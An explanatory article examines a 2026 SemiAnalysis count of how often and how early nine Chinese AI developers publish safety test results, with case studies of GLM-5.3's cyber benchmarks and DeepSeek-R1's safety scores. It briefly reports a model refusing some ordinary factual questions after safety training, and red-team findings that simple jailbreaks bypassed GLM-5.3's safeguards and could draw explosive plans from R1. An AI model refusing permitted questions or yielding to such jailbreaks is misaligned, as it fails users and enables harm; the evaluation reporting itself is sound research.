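# When Chinese AI developers publish safety results: before or after launch, in SemiAnalysis's 2026 review

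## What SemiAnalysis counted

Companies that build large AI models usually test them for safety, for example by asking a model for help with a crime and recording whether it complies. Some keep the results private, while others may publish them on the day the model comes out or months later, when people have already built products on it. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of how often, and how early, nine leading Chinese developers publish safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report of 9 October, says that SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. For nine models, or 1.1%, the results were available at or before launch.

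Both percentages depend heavily on what the firm counted as a model and as a safety result. The 857 models are not all separate flagship systems, and the 826 with no counted result may still have been tested.

### The firm and its article

SemiAnalysis is a technology research firm based in California. It sells a subscription newsletter about chips, AI and the policy contest between the United States and China, and it often gathers its own data. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a typical example of its work, examined bottlenecks in Chinese production of AI chips. More recently, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) used the firm's data to argue that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, and declared that an "Intelligence War" had begun. The firm therefore treats Chinese AI as part of a rivalry and has its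 own views about it. That is a reason to look closely at its method, although the count concerns public documents, which anyone can look for.

SemiAnalysis published the count in *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier* on 8 October 2026. The title echoes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, urged leading labs to slow the improvement of their models. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, dismissed the call as a bid to keep market dominance.

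SemiAnalysis examined the Chinese side of that debate. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), a summary for the Russian news site SecurityLab, reports that SemiAnalysis concluded that safety policy in China currently affects services already in operation more than the pace at which developers build and release frontier models. The count of published results is part of the evidence for this, but it is indirect, because how much a developer publishes doesn't necessarily show how fast it is moving.

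### Releases, tests and system cards

SemiAnalysis counted releases, meaning each named model or variant that a developer made available. Developers usually train a family of models under one brand name, in sizes ranging from one that runs on a laptop to one that needs a group of servers. They may later replace a model with an updated snapshot under a new date or version number. Each size or snapshot can respond differently to a harmful request, so testing one does not show how the others behave.

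A safety evaluation tests for something a model does, or could do, that might cause harm. Behavioural safety tests look at how a model responds to harmful or adversarial requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a recent example, an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Answering harmless requests matters because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones but be useless. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, in which testers apply common techniques for getting round refusals, known as jailbreaks. A model's ability to withstand them is called jailbreak resistance.

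Dangerous-capability evaluations instead test whether a model could materially help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or could escape human control. Testers learn little from a refusal, because the concern is what the model could do if its safeguards failed. They may therefore test a version without the safeguards, and may give it software tools and many attempts at each task. *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It notes where a developer tested a "helpful-only" model, which is one without safety mitigations, or reported results in hacking exercises as "pass@12", which credits the model if any of twelve attempts succeeds. For several developers, the entry reads "No tests reported".

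Much of this information comes from system cards, also called model cards, in which developers report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Cards vary a good deal in content, and a developer can publish one without disclosing any safety results. For example, if the developer lists scores in mathematics and coding and then says only that the model went through safety training, the card contains no safety result.

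Many Chinese releases are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall those copies, whereas it can change or withdraw a closed model that stays on its own servers. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Chinese open-weight models as spreading around the world, in a market where companies can choose from dozens of models to build products on. Open release can also affect the count, because a developer that offers a model family for download normally posts each size under its own name, and each name can then be counted as a release.

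### What a document had to contain

In the article, SemiAnalysis defined disclosure as specific results tied to a named model, including results from tests of harmful output, jailbreak resistance, toxicity, privacy, refusal behaviour or dangerous capabilities. The Russian economic news agency ПРАЙМ, in *Reuters* (2026), reproduced this definition from the Reuters report.

To count, a document had to report a safety finding about an identifiable model and, as Antipov puts it, a particular version of that model. Suppose a developer releases a model called Example-32B and writes that it "complied with 4 of 200 harmful requests". That statement would count, but a high score for Example-32B on a mathematics examination would not, because it has nothing to do with safety. The statement "our models refuse 98% of harmful requests" would not count either, because it doesn't name a model, so a user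 of Example-32B cannot tell whether the figure applies.

The description "safety-trained" fails for a more basic reason. It describes what the developer did during training and omits how the finished model performed in tests. One safety-trained model can fail at the first jailbreak attempt while another withstands most of them. Outsiders can't use the phrase to compare models or try to reproduce a result, and a developer could truthfully apply it to almost any chatbot on the market.

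The test is lenient in another respect, because one specific result on any of the listed subjects is enough. A release with a single toxicity score falls in the same group as one with a long report on cyber and biological risks. The figure of 31 therefore counts releases with at least one specific public result, not thorough safety reports.

### The four groups

The nine developers are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The first four are large internet companies with businesses well beyond AI; ByteDance created TikTok, for example, and Baidu runs a search engine. The other five are younger companies that concentrate on AI models. The list leaves out some Chinese firms that build models, such as Huawei and SenseTime, so the totals don't cover the whole Chinese industry.

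SemiAnalysis sorted their releases into four groups according to the best evidence it could find.

| What SemiAnalysis found for the release | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A published safety result for the named model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A claim of evaluation, without figures | 10 | 1.2% |
| A mention only in press or investor accounts | 3 | 0.4% |
| Nothing | 813 | 94.9% |
| Total | 857 | 100% |

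The four groups add up to 857. (The percentages add up to 100.1 because of rounding.)

The share is low mainly because SemiAnalysis found no public statement about safety testing for the great majority of releases. A looser definition of disclosure would have changed it little, since the two middle groups hold only 13 releases between them. Counting bare claims of evaluation would have raised the share from 3.6% to 4.8%, and adding the press and investor accounts would have brought it to 5.1%.

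The group of 813 needs more careful interpretation because it depends on what a search found. SemiAnalysis warns that unpublished tests may exist, and China Economic Review and Antipov repeat the warning. This matters because Chinese rules require some safety testing that never becomes public. A search can also miss published documents, such as a page that a company has since taken down or an appendix to a technical paper under a slightly different model name. A few missed documents would change the 813 very little, but five more finds would raise the 31 by about a sixth.

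### How counting variants affects the share

The developers averaged about 95 releases each, far more than the number of major new models any company could bring out in the period. Across the nine companies, that works out to twelve or more releases a month. The count is this high because SemiAnalysis counted variants separately. For example, every size and every snapshot of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, is a separate release.

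The percentage can change greatly depending on whether every release is counted or only flagship models. Suppose one developer releases a single model and publishes safety results for it, while another releases a family of nine and publishes results only for the largest. Safety results then exist for 20% of the ten releases but 100% of the two flagship models, even though the companies' conduct is the same in both counts.

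Other comparisons use the flagship model as their unit. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) uses one leading model per company, with Qwen3-Max representing Alibaba, R1 DeepSeek and GLM-4.6 Z.ai. Percentages from such a table are not comparable with SemiAnalysis's 3.6%. That figure can be compared with an American company's record only if the company's variants are counted in the same way.

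Counting variants probably makes the Chinese developers look less forthcoming than counting only flagships would, because a company with limited time for testing will likely test its most prominent model first. The size of the difference is hard to estimate without a list of which releases were flagships. If, for example, 100 of the 857 releases were flagships and all 31 results belonged to them, 31% of flagships would have results, compared with 3.6% of all releases, and 9% would have had them by launch day, compared with 1.1%. Even on those generous assumptions, most flagships would have had no published result, at launch or later.

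Antipov gives a separate figure for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and have lately advanced fastest. Of the reasoning model releases, 93% have no published test results, compared with 96% of all releases. Leaving out the other models therefore makes little difference, though reasoning models also come in variants, so the same reservation applies.

Counting variants still has some merit. Many people who run open-weight models choose a small one because it is cheaper and fits their hardware, and a test of the largest model in the family may not show how theirs will respond to a jailbreak. They need to know whether results exist for the version they run, and a count of releases comes closer to measuring that than a count of flagships.

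The count is much less suitable for ranking the nine companies. SemiAnalysis warns that developers count variants differently. One company may give a new name to every size and monthly update, while another releases comparable changes under an existing name. The first will have more releases, so its share will be lower unless it publishes results for each one, even if it tests just as much. It will also count for more in the combined total, so the 3.6% reflects the habits of companies with many named releases more than those with few. A single percentage for everything since 2021 also mixes early models with those of 2026, so a recent improvement in publishing habits would barely show.

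According to ПРАЙМ, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier model together with public dangerous-capability evaluations covering cyber risks, biological risks and loss of control. This finding concerns frontier models and does not depend on how many variants each company named.

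## How the publication lag was measured

To sort the 31 releases with safety results by timing, SemiAnalysis needed the date each model became available and the date its first safety result came out. The publication lag is the number of days between them. A release has an at-launch result if its first safety result came out on or before launch day, and a post-launch result if it came out later. Both dates are harder to determine than they sound, and when the gap is short, using a different date can change which group a release falls into.

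### The launch date

Developers often release a model in stages. They may start with a preview, an unfinished version that the public or a small group of customers can try. They may then put the finished model on a hosted service, meaning their own chatbot or a paid connection that lets other companies' software use the model. If the model is open-weight, the developer also posts its parameters for download, sometimes the same day and sometimes weeks later.

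Each of these dates can be justified. People can run into harmful output from the first day they use a model, which favours the date of the preview or the hosted service. The developer cannot take back the weights after posting them, which favours the date they are posted. A safety result published after the service opens but before the weights are posted is too late for the service's first users, but early enough for a company deciding whether to download the model.

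Names further complicate the choice of launch date. A preview with its own name could count as a separate release with its own launch date, and a result for the finished model would then not count as a result for the preview. Models of different sizes in the same family may also launch at different times. The software developer Simon Willison writes that Alibaba's Qwen team released its vision model Qwen2.5-VL in January 2025 with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters, and later added a version with 32 billion. A single launch date for "Qwen2.5-VL" would therefore give the wrong lag for at least one of the four models.

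### The date of the first result

A developer may publish a blog post on launch day, a technical paper weeks later and a revised paper months after that. The relevant date is when the developer first published a document with a specific safety result for the model.

Revised papers are the easiest to misdate, because a paper usually keeps its title across versions and readers often cite it by the date of the first one. If the developer added the safety results in the second version, the first date makes them look earlier than they were. DeepSeek-R1's safety results, for example, came in a later version of its paper.

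The table uses an invented case to show how much these choices can matter. A developer opens a preview of Example-32B on 1 March, puts the model on its hosted service on 15 March and posts the weights on 1 April. In the middle column, the first safety figures appear in a blog post on 20 March. In the right-hand column, the blog post has no figures, and the first appear in a revised paper on 10 June.

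| Date taken as the launch | First result on 20 March | First result on 10 June |
|---|---:|---:|
| Preview, 1 March | 19 days after launch | 101 days after launch |
| Hosted service, 15 March | 5 days after launch | 87 days after launch |
| Weights, 1 April | 12 days before launch | 70 days after launch |

If the blog post counts as publication, the result came out at launch under one definition of launch and after launch under the other two. Counting the revised paper instead makes the result late under all three definitions, and only the length of the lag differs. The choice of launch date therefore matters most for releases whose results came out within a few weeks of launch.

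It is also unclear whether results must come from the developer, because the definition that ПРАЙМ quotes from SemiAnalysis does not specify who must publish them. Outside testers often work to their own timetable. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes a programme run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Companies register their models, the tests take place in June and July, and the institute then issues certificates and publicizes results. A model released in January would have no result from this programme until at least June, however quickly its developer had tested it. If SemiAnalysis counted such results, some of the lags reflect a tester's schedule rather than a developer's decision.

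Antipov, China Economic Review and ПРАЙМ all report how many models had published safety results by launch, but none explains which launch date SemiAnalysis used or how it dated revised papers. The at-launch figure is therefore best read as approximate, because a different rule might add or remove a few releases, a large change to a group of nine.

### Nine, sixteen and six

According to Antipov, nine releases had safety results at or before launch and 16 had them only afterwards. The median lag for the late results was 42 days and the longest was 349 days. Of the three sources, only Antipov, a secondary one, reports the count of 16 and the two lags.

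The nine and the 16 add up to 25, which leaves six of the 31 releases unexplained. If all six had post-launch results, the late total would be 22, but Antipov gives 16. SemiAnalysis may have been unable to date the six releases or their results, or it may have excluded them because the results came from someone other than the developer. Antipov may also have left out a category or mixed two units, since the summary refers to 31 "releases" but 16 "models". Nothing in the three accounts supports one explanation over the others, so the reason for the gap is unknown.

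The median lag for the 16 late releases was 42 days, the midpoint between the eighth and ninth shortest lags. About half of these releases therefore had no public safety result for at least the first six weeks. The median does not show how widely the lags varied. The same median could result from lags all close to 42 days or from lags ranging from a week to most of a year. The maximum of 349 days describes only one release.

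The 42-day figure covers only releases whose safety results came out after launch, so it isn't the usual wait for a safety result from a Chinese developer. It leaves out the nine releases with no wait. If they counted as lags of zero, the median for the 25 releases with results would be the fourth-shortest of the late lags, which is probably well below 42 days. The figure also leaves out the far larger number of releases for which SemiAnalysis found no result. These make up more than half of the 857 releases, so there is no median lag for the full set.

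### Three ways to state the share

Nine at-launch results can be 1.1%, 29% or 36%, depending on the denominator.

Of 857 Chinese releases, nine (1.1%) had a public safety result on the day people could start using them. This share depends on both whether the developer published a result and whether it did so in time.

Excluding releases with no published result, nine of 31 (29%) are known to have had one by launch. The 31 include six unexplained releases, none of which are counted in the nine, so 29% is a minimum if SemiAnalysis could not date them. If all six had results by launch, the share would be 15 of 31, or 48%.

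The 36% figure is nine of the 25 releases with a reported order, and it is the best estimate of how results divide between at-launch and post-launch when the order is known. It represents all 31 releases only if the six without a reported order would have divided in roughly the same way, and there is no evidence on whether they would.

The two higher percentages are easy to misread. "36% of Chinese safety results come out by launch" may fairly describe the 25, but a reader could take it to mean that more than a third of Chinese models launch with safety results. By SemiAnalysis's count, about one in 95 do. The higher percentages are also much more sensitive to a single dating decision. If one of the 16 late releases turned out to have had its result on launch day, the 36% would rise to 40%, while the 1.1% would rise to 1.2%.

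### The effect of the cut-off

SemiAnalysis included models released up to 15 September 2026, so developers of the most recent ones had little time to publish results after launch. Suppose a developer released a model on 1 September and published safety results on 13 October, after the median lag of 42 days. A search on 15 September would have found nothing, and the model would have been counted as having no published results.

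It is unclear whether the cut-off applied to documents as well as releases. China Economic Review and ПРАЙМ give 15 September as the cut-off for releases, but neither they nor Antipov mention one for documents. SemiAnalysis published its article on 8 October, so it could have continued looking for results up to 23 days after the cut-off for releases. That would have caught some more late results, but not the one in the example.

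A cut-off date lowers the number of post-launch results and also makes the lags of recent models look shorter than they are, because only the results published soon after launch are out by then. Suppose a developer released five models on 1 August 2025 and published safety results for them after 10, 20, 40, 60 and 200 days. By 15 September 2026 all five results would be public, with a median lag of 40 days. If the developer released five more models on 1 August 2026 and kept to the same schedule, only the first three results would be public by 15 September, with a median lag of 20 days. The developer would appear to have published fewer results and halved its lag.

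A fair comparison between years would count results over the same number of days after each release. In this example, counting only results from the first 45 days would give three results and a median of 20 days in both years. To allow for lags up to the 349-day maximum, SemiAnalysis would have to exclude every model released after 1 October 2025, which would remove the most recent year of Chinese releases.

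Results published at launch do not have this problem, so the cut-off has no effect on the nine or the 1.1%. It does tend to raise the 29% and the 36%, because those calculations could include a September release with results at launch but not one with results in October.

The cut-off probably has little effect on the totals. The nine companies averaged about 12.5 releases a month over the whole period, or about 17 in 42 days. If those 17 received late results at the same rate as the full set, 16 in 857, the expected number missing would be about a third of one release. Antipov writes that the pace of releases is rising, so 17 may be too low, but even three times as many releases would raise the expected number missing to only about one. Some older models with unusually long lags would be missing too. The cut-off therefore doesn't explain the low overall share well, but it is a serious problem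 for any claim that developers have recently become faster or slower.

### Why the cases are not independent

The 31 releases with results may come from far fewer than 31 decisions to publish. If a developer releases a family in five sizes and publishes one paper with a safety score for each, SemiAnalysis counts five releases with results. If that paper is out by launch day, it could account for five of the nine releases with results by launch.

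A document that covers several releases can also give them different lags. Suppose Alibaba had published safety results for all four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on the day it released the 32-billion-parameter model. That model would have had an at-launch result, and the other three would have had post-launch results with lags of some weeks, even though all four results came from one decision to publish. Several of the 16 late releases could likewise share a document, in which case the 42-day median might largely reflect the timing of two or three papers.

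The number of documents behind the 31 is unclear. Antipov refers to nine "materials" that were out by launch, which might mean nine separate documents or, loosely, results for nine releases.

SemiAnalysis set out to count every release by the nine companies, not a sample, so if its search was thorough, nine is the actual number of releases that had safety results by launch. But nine is too few to show whether developers are getting better. If developers were equally likely to produce an at-launch result in the first and second halves of the period, chance alone would still split nine independent results 6 to 3 or more unevenly about 51% of the time, and 7 to 2 or more unevenly about 18% of the time. The probability falls below 5%, the conventional threshold for statistical significance, only when the split is at least 8 to 1.

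Those probabilities assume nine independent results. If three of the nine came from one paper, a single decision could make an even record look like a surge. The number of releases has also grown, so the number of at-launch results would probably have risen in recent years even if the share of releases with them had stayed the same. To detect a trend, SemiAnalysis would need to count the releases and separate safety documents in each year and follow every model for the same length of time.

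## The nine releases with results at launch

Press accounts of the SemiAnalysis article name only two of the nine releases with results at launch: DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu) unveiled in August 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, GLM-5.3 was the only frontier release it tracked in 2026 that had safety documentation at launch.

At launch, Z.ai published detailed figures on how well GLM-5.3 attacks software, while DeepSeek published, at most, one score for how well DeepSeek-V3 judges answers that other models have written.

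### What the nine documents covered

Antipov writes that only four of the nine documents described behavioural safety, and only three included checks of a model's capability for cyberattacks or biological harm. Depending on how many did both, between two and five did neither and must have qualified on some other ground, such as a privacy test.

If each document covers one release, four of the 857 releases (0.5%) had public behavioural results by launch, and three (0.4%) had a public check of cyber or biological capabilities.

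The two kinds of test can lead to opposite conclusions about how safe a model is. A model that always agrees to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium but gives useless instructions may be less dangerous than one that refuses nine times in ten and answers correctly the tenth time.

For an example of behavioural findings, take the assessment of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. This finding concerns biology, but it isn't a measure of biological capability, because it shows which questions the model will answer and not whether the answers are any good. (The assessment came from an outside tester and is not one of the nine documents.)

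GLM-5.3's launch results measure how often the model could break into software, but not whether it would refuse a criminal who asked it to.

### GLM-5.3's cyber tests

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company announced the model on 14 August and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. It posted the weights on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

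*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a news summary, quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. The researcher knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of model weights.

Axios reported GLM-5.3's main cyber score on the day of the announcement. GLM-5.3 therefore has a result at launch whether its launch date is 14 August or 28 August.

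The most complete figures are in Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, which accompanies the downloadable weights. Z.ai tested the model on three cyber benchmarks. CyberGym measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker could use. ExploitGym and ExploitBench measure whether it can develop an exploit, a working way to use such a flaw. The table compares GLM-5.3 with its predecessor and two leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

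| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CyberGym, score in % | 84.5 | 77.2 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved of 869, 2-hour limit | 105 | 29 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved of 869, 6-hour limit | 130 | 39 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench, average coverage score | 54.4 | 24.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

(Z.ai lists Fable 5 "w/ fallback" and does not explain the phrase. The ExploitGym figures may also have come out after 14 August, since Axios mentions only the other two benchmarks.)

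Z.ai describes in notes under its results how it ran the tests. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 had one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, with no time limit and maximum reasoning effort. Z.ai removed information from Git, the system programmers use to record changes to their code, because that record could reveal where a flaw is. It also blocked the model's access to all but a few internet addresses, such as those needed to install basic tools.

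On ExploitGym, Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's text generation speed, so that a slow connection would not count against a model. ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, each in three revisions. A model may exchange up to 300 rounds of messages with the test environment and gets credit for every capability it achieves in any of the three revisions.

The ExploitGym results are a better indication of danger than the CyberGym score. All eight models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77% and 85% on CyberGym, so the benchmark barely distinguishes them. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 15% of the tasks within six hours, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34%. GLM-5.3 thus matched the best American models at finding flaws but was much worse at turning them into attacks.

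GLM-5.3 also solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2 under either time limit. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) dates GLM-5.2 to June, two months earlier. The two models share a base model, and Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. A customer who relied on GLM-5.2's exploit scores would have badly underestimated GLM-5.3, which supports SemiAnalysis's decision to count only results for a particular version.

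The scores probably understate what a determined attacker could do with the model. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 had one attempt at each task, and it solved 25 more tasks when given six hours instead of two. An attacker can run it longer and retry failed tasks. Z.ai also doesn't say whether it tested a version without safeguards, so refusals may have lowered the score.

### What Z.ai left out

The GLM-5.3 model card covers cyber risks but has no results for biological risks or loss of control. Antipov writes that GLM-5.3 came closer than the other releases to an evaluation of dangerous capabilities. This is consistent with the finding that no major Chinese developer had covered all three risks at a frontier launch.

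Z.ai lists the cyber scores in the same table as its coding scores, where higher is better, rather than presenting them as a risk assessment. It does not name a score that would have led it to withhold the model. It discusses the scores under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability" and writes that the capability developed faster than it expected. Axios reports, however, that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise on cyber tasks. Both could be true if the practice worked better than Z.ai had planned, but the capability was at least partly a goal of the training.

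The card also has no behavioural results, such as refusal rates or tests of jailbreak resistance. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. These descriptions would not have counted as a safety result without figures for how well the safeguards work.

Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, supplied some of the missing figures. On 29 September, 46 days after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques had bypassed the safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts in simulated tests.

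IT之家 quotes Z.ai as saying that it used the two-week delay for an additional, comprehensive safety assessment, but the card contains no results from it. The public learned how well the model could attack software, but not what Z.ai found when it tested its safeguards against misuse.

Axios reports that on 14 August Z.ai also claimed, on a new disclosure site, that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. This is arguably better evidence of real-world ability than a benchmark, because nobody had prepared the flaws as test questions. But the total covers several GLM models, so it is not a result for GLM-5.3 in particular.

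### DeepSeek-V3's one safety score

DeepSeek published its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) when it released the model. The report mainly covers the model's design, training cost and performance, and has no section on harmful requests, jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities. The part that best fits SemiAnalysis's definition is the "Safety" column in a table of RewardBench scores, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0.

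RewardBench tests how well a model can judge answers. Developers use such judges, called reward models, to score the answers of a model in training so that it learns to produce more of the good ones. Each item has a request and two answers, one of which the benchmark's creators marked as better. The judge has to pick that answer, and guessing would be right about half the time.

In the safety part, the better answer to a dangerous request is a refusal. Some requests only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program, and for these the better answer is the helpful one. DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0, which means it picked the better answer in roughly seven out of eight cases.

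The RewardBench score shows that DeepSeek-V3 can usually recognize a safe answer, but not that it gives one. A model may prefer a refusal to bomb-making instructions when comparing the two, and still write the instructions when a user asks for them. The score is therefore not a behavioural result. It also doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, since the model only has to choose between existing answers.

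The press accounts do not specify which passage SemiAnalysis counted. If it was this column, DeepSeek-V3 is probably one of the two to five documents that covered neither behavioural safety nor dangerous capabilities. A stricter reader could reasonably exclude DeepSeek-V3, leaving eight releases with at-launch results, or 0.9% of the 857.

### Two earlier candidates

Launch documents from other Chinese developers suggest what some of the seven unnamed releases might be. The strongest candidate is a member of Alibaba's Qwen2 family, which the Qwen team introduced in June 2024 with the blog post *Hello Qwen2*. The team gave its largest model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, unsafe requests in several languages involving illegal activity, fraud, pornography and privacy. The team published the share that drew a harmful response and concluded that the model was about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4 and significantly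 safer than Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

These figures concern harmful output, belong to a named model and came out on launch day, so they appear to meet SemiAnalysis's definition. Because they also come from a behavioural safety test, Qwen2-72B-Instruct may well be one of the four releases with such results, but no press account confirms that SemiAnalysis counted it.

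The Qwen team introduced five sizes of Qwen2 that day and published safety figures only for the largest. Even if SemiAnalysis counted the post, only one of the five sizes had a result at launch.

GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and Zhipu released in August 2022, is a weaker candidate. Its paper, *GLM-130B: An Open Bilingual Pre-trained Model*, has an appendix on bias and toxicity. In one test, the researchers gave the model the opening of a sentence and measured how toxic its continuation was. GLM-130B came out before ChatGPT, when developers mostly released models that continued text and had little or no training in refusing requests. Toxicity tests were therefore a natural way to look for harmful output.

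The toxicity scores fit the definition, but the researchers posted the paper in October 2022, about two months after they released the model. Unless they published the same figures elsewhere in August, GLM-130B has a post-launch result and is not one of the nine.

### Z.ai's yearly record

SemiAnalysis found that Z.ai was the only one of the nine developers with a published safety result in every year since 2022. If each year's result concerned a different release, Z.ai made at least five of the 31 releases with results, one for each year from 2022 to 2026.

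The record covers results published at any time, so it does not show that Z.ai usually publishes by launch. A company that released a model every January and published its safety results every March would have an unbroken yearly record but no results at launch. GLM-130B's paper, for example, could give Zhipu a result for 2022, even though it came out two months after the model.

A yearly record also shows little about how many of a company's models have results. A year counts as having results if the company published one toxicity score for one model, even if it released twenty others without any.

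GLM-5.3 is the only Z.ai release that the press accounts place among the nine. GLM-5.2 came out two months earlier, and if SemiAnalysis tracked it as a frontier release, it had no safety documentation at launch. Z.ai may have changed its practice over the summer, or it may have treated GLM-5.3 as a special case because of the model's cyber capability. The figures Z.ai published also helped sell the model, since they put GLM-5.3 level with the best American models on CyberGym. They are therefore weak evidence that Z.ai would publish an unflattering result, such as a high jailbreak rate, at its next launch.

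## Results published after launch, and models with none

Five of the nine developers, including Z.ai, are start-ups, and those five account for 20 of the 31 releases with safety results. SemiAnalysis's totals by company include results published at any time.

| Developer | Releases | With a safety result | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alibaba | 238 | 7 | 2.9% |
| Tencent | 133 | 1 | 0.8% |
| ByteDance | 120 | 2 | 1.7% |
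| Baidu | 49 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Four large companies together | 540 | 11 | 2.0% |
| Five start-ups together | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
| Total | 857 | 31 | 3.6% |

The start-ups' share is about three times that of the large companies. The gap comes more from the total number of releases than from the number with results. Each start-up averages four releases with results, and each large company just under three, but the large companies average 135 releases in total, more than twice the start-ups' 63.

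Some of those extra releases are probably minor variants, but variants are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The four large companies' 11 results would make up 6.3% of their releases only if they had about 174 releases, which would mean that roughly two-thirds of the 540 were minor variants.

A start-up may also have more to gain from publishing. *LLM History Series*, a set of online lecture slides, notes that DeepSeek's open releases help it recruit, and that the hedge fund High-Flyer funds its research from trading revenue. The slides suggest that this funding may be why DeepSeek publishes more of its methods than many other Chinese labs. That is a guess about one company, and a lab that publishes its training methods won't necessarily publish safety results.

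The table does not show timing, and the press accounts do not break down at-launch results by company. At least two of the nine releases with results by launch, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.3, came from start-ups. If those were the only two, 0.6% of the start-ups' releases would have had results by launch, compared with 1.3% for the large companies. The start-ups would have the higher share only if they made at least four of the nine. They publish safety results for a larger share of their releases, but they may not do so sooner.

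### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous outside China, on 20 January 2025, along with its weights and a technical report. The report described how DeepSeek trained the model to reason and how well it did in mathematics and coding, but had no section on safety tests.

It did contain one remark about refusals. R1 scored 63.7% on a test of factual questions in Chinese, lower than DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek explained that R1 declined some of the questions after its safety training, and would have scored over 70% without that training. This doesn't show whether R1 refuses harmful requests, though a very lenient reader could count it as a result about refusal behaviour.

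The safety results came out on 17 September 2025, 240 days after the release, when the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. DeepSeek had added safety material in response to the journal's reviewers, so the results might have come out later still, or never, if the company had not submitted the paper to a journal. Most of the figures are in a long supplementary file. (DeepSeek made other disclosures there too. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from a Stanford research centre, links to the file in its account of the company's training data.)

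DeepSeek ran behavioural safety tests on R1. It used six public benchmarks, which cover openly dangerous requests, social bias, attempts to trick a model into helping, and harmless questions that only sound dangerous. It also wrote its own test questions, tried them in dozens of languages and combined them with jailbreaks.

R1 scored above 94 out of 100 on five of the six benchmarks. The exception was HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that range from help with weapons to copyrighted song lyrics. The table compares R1 with other models on HarmBench and on the average of all six benchmarks. Higher scores are safer.

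| Model | HarmBench, model alone | HarmBench, with DeepSeek's filter | Average of six, model alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.0 | 89.3 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning hidden | 58.0 | 96.3 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.0 | 96.0 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | n/a | 92.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3 | n/a | 94.6 |

The filter is a separate system that DeepSeek runs on its own service. It searches conversations for risky keywords and has DeepSeek-V3 review the ones it flags. People who download R1 don't get the filter, so the score that applies to them is 35.0 unless they build something similar.

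DeepSeek concluded that R1 without the filter had a moderate level of safety, comparable to GPT-4o. That is generous given the HarmBench result, where R1 scored less than half as high as GPT-4o. DeepSeek was more direct about jailbreaks, warning that they could get R1 to produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that the model's better reasoning could make such plans more workable.

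By the time these figures came out, DeepSeek had stopped using the original R1 in its own chatbot. It had released an updated version in May 2025 and replaced that with V3.1 in August. The results were still useful to people running the January weights but came too late for anyone who had used R1 through DeepSeek's service.

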